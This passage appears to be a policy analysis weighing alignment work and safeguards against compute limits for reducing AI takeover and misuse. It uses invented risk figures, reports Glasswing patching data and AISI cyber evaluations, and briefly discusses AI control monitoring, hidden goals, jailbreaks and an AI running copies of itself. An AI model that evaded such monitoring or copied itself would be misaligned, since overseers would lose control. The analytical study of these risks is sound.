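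Carlsmith's main reason for continuing technical work is that it could save humanity whether or not governments limit compute. It may be the only protection if they don't, and even if they do, somebody has to make the next generation of AI safe before the limits fail. Devoting all effort to a ban makes sense only for someone highly confident that nothing but a ban lasting several decades can prevent extinction, and he doesn't think the evidence justifies that confidence.

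## Which buys more safety for its cost?

Delay is most valuable when defenders use it to make attacks harder. Suppose they repair a tenth of the remaining weaknesses in the world's software each month (an invented rate). If criminals have to wait 4 months for a model that can exploit those weaknesses, 66% are left when it arrives. If they have to wait 10 months, 35% are left. Later months are less valuable because defenders repair 10% of the original total in the first month but only about 4% in the tenth. If defenders repair nothing, the delay postpones the damage without reducing it.

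### Using the time

Toner bases her policy on this use of delay. She accepts that AI could soon make catastrophic attacks much easier, that enough people would attempt them, and that society couldn't reliably stop them all. But she disagrees with Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that the only answer is to indefinitely keep dangerous models from spreading. Their paper proposes tracking chips, locking down model weights and building safeguards into models. Toner is open to all three measures as ways to gain time, but thinks that permanent versions would restrict freedom and fail anyway.

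Toner would use the time for large projects, many of which don't involve AI. Governments could help power and water companies rework their security and plan how the economy would recover from a major cyberattack. Against engineered diseases, they could screen orders for synthetic DNA, stockpile protective equipment, expand disease monitoring and develop vaccines that work against many viruses. She isn't an expert in either field and offers these as examples of the scale she has in mind.

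Governments can lengthen this window by delaying the date when an ability becomes widely available, or by forecasting the ability so that they can start preparing earlier. Toner thought that defenders already had a clear forecast for AI that helps novices make known viruses, since OpenAI had described its models as "on the cusp" of doing so. Hong and colleagues' trial found no clear gain from AI in real laboratory work in mid-2025, so defenders may have had more time than she thought.

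Her plan could fail if AI improves very fast. Defenders might face several new threats within a few years, along with economic disruption and conflict between states, and she is pessimistic about humanity's chances in that case. Somebody might also discover a technique that makes models people have already downloaded much better at hacking, which would leave defenders no time to prepare. Some defences might also take too long to build.

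The argument also doesn't cover AI takeover. Societies have often adapted when bad people got new tools, but they have no experience with machines more capable than themselves. Toner has noticed that many people who call for nonproliferation fear takeover at least as much as misuse, and want to delay open releases by only a year or two. A comparison based on misuse alone leaves out much of their reason for wanting limits.

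### Did defenders use their head start?

Anthropic tried something like Toner's plan in April 2026. It gave about 50 organisations that build or maintain important software early access to Mythos Preview, its strongest hacking model, and withheld it from the public. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) explains that at the time no company, including Anthropic, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of such a model. The organisations' head start therefore came from limiting access to the model, not from alignment.

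Within about a month, the partners had found more than ten thousand flaws that they or the model rated high or critical. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model. Companies using the publicly available Claude Opus 4.7 patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. These companies were repairing their own code and could assign paid staff to the work.

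Volunteers maintain much of the world's open-source software, and they fixed flaws more slowly. Some asked Anthropic to send fewer reports because they couldn't keep up. The dashboard that Anthropic (2026) publishes shows how few of the suspected flaws had been through the whole process by 2 November:

| Stage | Number of flaws |
|---|---|
| Suspected by Claude models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
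| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers, some without review | 5,087 |
| Patched by maintainers | 629 |

Maintainers had patched about 12% of the flaws reported to them. That share should rise, because Anthropic sent many of the reports recently and maintainers usually get 90 days before the details become public. But nearly seven months of early access had led to only 629 known repairs, out of almost 38,000 suspected flaws.

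Patrick Garrity, of the security company VulnCheck, is more critical. In September he could find only 202 fixed flaws in Anthropic's public ledger, although the dashboard then gave the number as 421 (*The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, 2026). *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Infosecurity Magazine, 2026) reports that the ledger showed 217 by November. Anthropic hadn't responded to the magazine's request for comment, and the ledger and dashboard figures remain unreconciled.

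Many of the unrepaired flaws may not matter much. Among the flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical and the maintainers only 51.3%. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program curl, received 45 reports and had analysed 34 of them by early November. He found that 19 weren't vulnerabilities and confirmed six as low in severity. A backlog of such reports is less dangerous than it looks, but sorting through it takes maintainers' time away from serious flaws.

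Users also have to install a patch before it protects them. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) describes a flaw in Linux that could let an attacker take over some servers without logging in. An Anthropic researcher reported it, and the Linux developers released a fix in mid-October. On 31 October, Ubuntu and Red Hat, two major suppliers of Linux, still listed their versions as vulnerable. A security researcher counted about 2.1 million servers where the affected feature was reachable and saw what looked like attackers searching for them.

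Attackers don't yet seem to have made much use of the many new flaws. Security organisations catalogued about 95,000 of them in 2026 up to mid-November, but only around 200 were on the US government's list of flaws that attackers are known to have exploited, Hackaday reported. Garrity told Open Source Security (2026) that the number of exploited flaws wasn't growing from year to year, based on data for the first half of 2026. The head start may explain these figures, but criminals may instead have been short of time or had easier ways to make money. The counts also leave out attacks that nobody noticed.

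In November, several groups began exploiting a flaw in OpenSSH, a program for logging in to computers remotely, within days of the flaw being made public. The US government gave its agencies three days to install the fix. The OpenSSH developers have seen other researchers independently find flaws that AI tools had already found. A suspected flaw therefore becomes riskier over the months it waits for review, because someone else may find it.

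Open-weight models lag far enough behind the best closed ones at hacking that defenders probably had a head start of several months. Well-staffed companies can fix a lot in that time, but volunteers have fixed much less. Giving volunteers money and staff might therefore improve security more than another month of delay would.

Defenders also have to deal with new abilities before they have finished with the old ones. In April, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete AISI's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports results from a harder simulation, with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. Both models solved it in every completed run, while OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards. If a new ability like this appears every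 six months and repairs take a year, defenders are always working on two sets of weaknesses at once.

### Safeguards and chip limits together

A malicious user takes the fastest route available, so the delays from safeguards and compute limits can't simply be added together. In the hypothetical case used earlier, safeguards would stop him for 12 months, but an open-weight model of the same ability arrives after 4. If limits on the compute of companies that make open-weight models delayed that model until month 10, he would have to wait 10 months instead of 4.

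| Measures | His quickest route | Delay | Weaknesses left at 10% repaired a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | Original model, at once | 0 months | 100% |
| Safeguards only | Open-weight model | 4 months | 66% |
| Compute limits only | Original model, at once | 0 months | 100% |
| Both | Open-weight model | 10 months | 35% |

Safeguards alone delay misuse by 4 months, compute limits alone don't delay it at all, and the two together delay it by 10 months. Limits therefore add 6 months when safeguards are already in place, and safeguards add 10 when limits are. If the safeguards cost $400 million, each month of delay they add costs $100 million without limits and $40 million with them. If the limits cost $3 billion, each month they add costs $500 million with safeguards in place, but without safeguards no amount of spending on limits would delay misuse.

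An economist might divide the credit using the Shapley value, which averages what each measure adds across the two orders in which a government could introduce them. Safeguards then get credit for 7 of the 10 months of delay and compute limits for 3. That could be a fair way to split the cost, but a government deciding what to do next should consider only what each measure would add to its existing policies.

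Tightening one measure alone soon stops helping. If stricter limits pushed the open-weight model back to month 20, the user would still break the safeguards at month 12, so the stricter limits would add only 2 months of delay. Better safeguards would help more at that point. The company could also keep its model from the public, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, and the user would then have to wait for the open-weight model. The company would lose sales and many defenders would lose the model's help, but nobody would have to rely on the model's refusals.

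A cap on the most advanced training runs, by contrast, shifts every date. Suppose a cap makes the ability appear 18 months later and the open-weight version still follows 10 months after that. The buffer remains 10 months, but the attack comes at month 28. Defenders can use the extra 18 months to replace old equipment or develop vaccines, but they can't use the new model to search for flaws during that time because it doesn't exist yet.

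### Adding up the risks

Both measures also affect the risk of takeover, so a fair comparison has to include it. Assume that takeover, catastrophic misuse and permanent tyranny created by the enforcement of compute limits are independent of one another:

total risk = 1 − (1 − takeover risk) × (1 − misuse risk) × (1 − tyranny risk)

Suppose, using invented figures, that the risk of AI takeover is 20% and the risk of misuse is 10%, which gives a combined risk of 28%. Suppose also that an alignment programme would halve the takeover risk but raise the misuse risk to 15%, because the help obedient systems give rulers would outweigh the effect of their refusals on criminals. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung worry about this kind of trade-off, though they give no numbers. Finally, suppose that limits on compute would instead reduce the takeover risk to 14% and the misuse risk to 8%.

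| Policy | Takeover | Misuse | Total before any tyranny from the limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 20% | 10% | 28.0% |
| Alignment | 10% | 15% | 23.5% |
| Compute limits | 14% | 8% | 20.9% |

Limits on compute leave less risk than alignment only if the chance that they create a permanent tyranny is below about 3.3%. If that chance is above about 9%, they are worse than doing nothing. The pause opponent quoted by Astral Codex Ten put it at 30–40% and so would reject the limits. Someone who expects an ordinary treaty with inspections to carry a 1% risk would prefer them to alignment.

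A government can use both measures. If each changes the risks by the same proportion whether or not the other is in place, using both gives a takeover risk of 7% and a misuse risk of 12%, for a combined risk of 18.2% before counting the risk of tyranny. Limits are then worth adding to alignment as long as their risk of tyranny is below about 6.5%, nearly twice the threshold for using them instead of alignment.

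Assuming that takeover and misuse are independent favours compute limits. The two might instead tend to happen in the same circumstances, such as a reckless race between weak governments. In the extreme case, the smaller risk occurs only where the larger one does, so the total risk equals the larger one. Alignment then leaves a total risk of 15% and compute limits leave 14%, and the limits lose their advantage once the risk of tyranny passes about 1.2%.

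### Dividing by the cost

Suppose the limits carry a 2% risk of tyranny, which brings the total risk under them to 22.5%. They remove 5.5 percentage points of risk, compared with 4.5 for alignment. If alignment costs 100 units and the limits cost 300, mostly in postponed benefits, alignment removes more risk per unit of cost.

The ranking can reverse if we count only marginal cost, which excludes whatever people would have spent anyway. Companies might spend 80 of the 100 units on alignment for commercial reasons, and that spending might produce 4 of the 4.5 points. Governments might spend 200 of the 300 units on export controls for military reasons, and that spending might produce only 1.5 of the 5.5 points. The remaining 20 units on alignment would then produce 0.5 points, or 0.025 per unit, while the remaining 100 units on compute limits would produce 4 points, or 0.04 per unit.

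| | Points removed | Cost | Points per 100 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment, full cost | 4.5 | 100 | 4.5 |
| Compute limits, full cost | 5.5 | 300 | 1.8 |
| Alignment, marginal cost | 0.5 | 20 | 2.5 |
| Compute limits, marginal cost | 4.0 | 100 | 4.0 |

In this example, the next unit of spending would buy more safety if it went to compute limits, although they look much worse at full cost. This assumes that companies have already paid for the most effective alignment work. If they have neglected safeguards against rare attacks, as they have some commercial reason to do, the last 20 units could buy far more than half a point.

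The cost of the limits matters even more. Harpaz estimates that a halt to new chips would cost roughly a thousand times as much as safety work. To be as cost-effective as alignment, which removes 4.5 percentage points, a halt would have to remove thousands, which is impossible. Only much cheaper limits, such as export controls or a cap on the largest training runs, could be more cost-effective.

The measure with the worse ratio can still be the better choice. The limits remove one more point of risk than alignment does and cost roughly 200 units more, so a government that could adopt only one measure, at full cost, should choose the limits if it values each point at more than that. Someone who thinks the survival of humanity is at stake may well value a point that highly.

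### What would change the ranking?

Changing one assumption at a time shows how easily the comparison of total risk can reverse. The limits carry a 2% risk of tyranny unless the table gives another figure.

| Assumption changed | Total with alignment | Total with compute limits | Lower risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.5% | 22.5% | Limits |
| Limits carry a 5% risk of tyranny | 23.5% | 24.8% | Alignment |
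| Alignment reduces misuse to 8% | 17.2% | 22.5% | Alignment |
| Alignment reduces takeover only to 16% | 28.6% | 22.5% | Limits |
| Limits reduce takeover only to 18% and misuse to 9% | 23.5% | 26.9% | Alignment |

The comparison depends heavily on how alignment affects misuse. Even if limits on compute carried no risk of tyranny, alignment would leave less total risk as long as it kept misuse below about 12%. Developers can influence this by choosing which alignment work to do. Making models resist jailbreaks should reduce misuse, while making them more obedient to whoever controls them may increase it.

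If alignment is very hard, attempting it could increase the total risk. In the fourth row, developers produce systems obedient enough for a dictator to use but only slightly less likely to take over. Compute limits have a clear advantage in that case because they don't require anyone to understand how to build a safe system. But they would have to last until somebody did, so Carlsmith would continue technical work alongside any limits.

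Fast progress in algorithms strengthens the case for alignment, because a given cut in compute then produces a shorter delay. Restricting research as well as compute would increase the risk of tyranny. The last row of the table shows what can happen when limits on compute lose much of their effect.

The choice also depends on how long defenders need. Maintainers took two weeks on average to patch a serious flaw found by Mythos Preview, according to Anthropic. An active software company can therefore patch many flaws in the four to seven months before open-weight models catch up, so safeguards or a restricted release may be enough. Replacing control systems in power stations or building vaccine factories takes years. Safeguards on closed models can't provide that much time, so it would have to come from limits on compute or on open-weight releases. A government also can't reverse an open-weight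 release if allowing it turns out to be a mistake. The Decoder quotes AISI's warning that the growing hacking skill of these models creates "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse".

Safeguards look best against criminals, and much worse against a ruler who can have a model retrained. Limits on chips can hold back a ruler's mass surveillance, but they may help him if he controls the chips. Against a company leader plotting in secret, audits of the model's training are probably a better investment than refusals or chip controls.

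### Measures that reduce both risks

Some policies may avoid the tradeoff between the risks of AI takeover and misuse. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung call these "uniform improvements". They list policies that reduce racing between companies or states, slow particularly dangerous kinds of AI development, and make developers liable for harm. Developers would also have to give outside experts full access to assess a system's risks before release, and submit a safety case, which is a structured argument that the system is safe enough for its intended use. Companies that rent out computing power would have to check who their customers are.

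These policies address causes that takeover and misuse share. A company rushing to beat a rival is more likely to skip tests for hidden goals and for jailbreaks. Outside experts with full access can look for both. Identity checks could stop a criminal from renting chips and might also hinder an AI system trying to run copies of itself.

Identity checks could also make safeguards hinder defenders less. Anthropic has begun a programme that lets verified security professionals use its models without some of the usual restrictions on hacking.

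Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that even if one of these policies is very effective against one risk, there is no clear reason to think it will increase the other. They take this as a reason, though not a conclusive one, to give governance more weight than narrow technical work. But they don't estimate how much risk each policy would remove or what it would cost. Slowing dangerous development also reduces both risks only if the authority enforcing the slowdown can't abuse its power. Liability laws and outside assessments are much easier to defend on that point than worldwide control of chips.

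For other policies, they expect a trade-off between the two risks in at least some realistic cases. More money for alignment research may make takeover less likely but misuse more likely, if current techniques have the effects they fear. Releasing a powerful model's weights lets more people misuse it and makes it harder to ensure that they run it safely, but it also helps independent safety researchers and prevents a few companies from holding all the power.

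They think social measures have more influence on misuse than on a sudden takeover. Misuse depends on people's motives, their resources and how closely others watch them. Once a system powerful enough to disempower humanity is free to act, society can do little. A gradual takeover, in which competition leads people to hand over more and more control, would leave more room for policy.

On the technical side, they suggest a research programme called "worst-case AI safety", which would look for ways to prevent takeover without giving anyone finer control over what a system does. One candidate is AI control, which means monitoring and restricting a system on the assumption that it may have bad goals. They also want pre-release tests to cover misuse by developers and by people who steal the weights, as well as by ordinary users.

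### Safety for each unit of usefulness

Developers often treat safety as something they gain by giving up usefulness. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* describes this view and its limits. In the model, a developer will give up only a limited amount of usefulness, its "safety budget", and chooses the measures that reduce risk most per unit of usefulness lost. Usefulness can mean sales, or how fast the developer progresses compared with one that ignored the danger.

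For example, suppose monitoring removes 3 points of risk and reduces usefulness by 1%, filters remove 2 points and reduce it by 1%, and audits remove 4 points and reduce it by 4%. A developer willing to lose 2% of usefulness would choose monitoring and filters, which together remove 5 points. Someone who wants more safety can try to raise that limit to 6%, so that the developer adds audits and removes 9 points. Or researchers can find a way to do the audits with a loss of only 1%. The developer would then choose audits and monitoring, and remove 7 points for the same 2% loss.

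The model fits best when the developer shares the concerns of the people asking for safety but has to hurry, perhaps because a rival is a year behind. It also fits when employees who understand the danger can bargain for a fixed amount of safety and choose the measures themselves. The model implies that research that makes the developer more capable may increase its safety budget, because a developer with a bigger lead in capabilities can spend more on safety. Redwood Research expects this effect to be weaker in practice because advances soon leak to rivals.

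The model fails when a company acts to satisfy people who have different beliefs about safety, such as regulators, the public or poorly informed staff. If a regulator demands audits because they are easy to inspect, the developer in the example gives up 4% of its usefulness to remove 4 points of risk, when it could have removed 5 points by giving up 2%. Redwood Research thinks such situations may be more important than those the model covers. It recommends asking in each case how much political effort a measure would take to secure, as well as how much usefulness the developer would lose.

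No single buyer pays for both alignment and compute limits. Companies pay for safeguards, while governments impose chip controls whose burden falls largely on chipmakers, customers and people waiting for new medicines. A company couldn't impose compute limits even if it found them the better bargain, and a government can't train a private company's model to refuse harmful requests. Governments can count chips much more easily than they can judge whether a model is aligned, so they may find compute limits easier to enforce even where alignment would remove more risk for the money.
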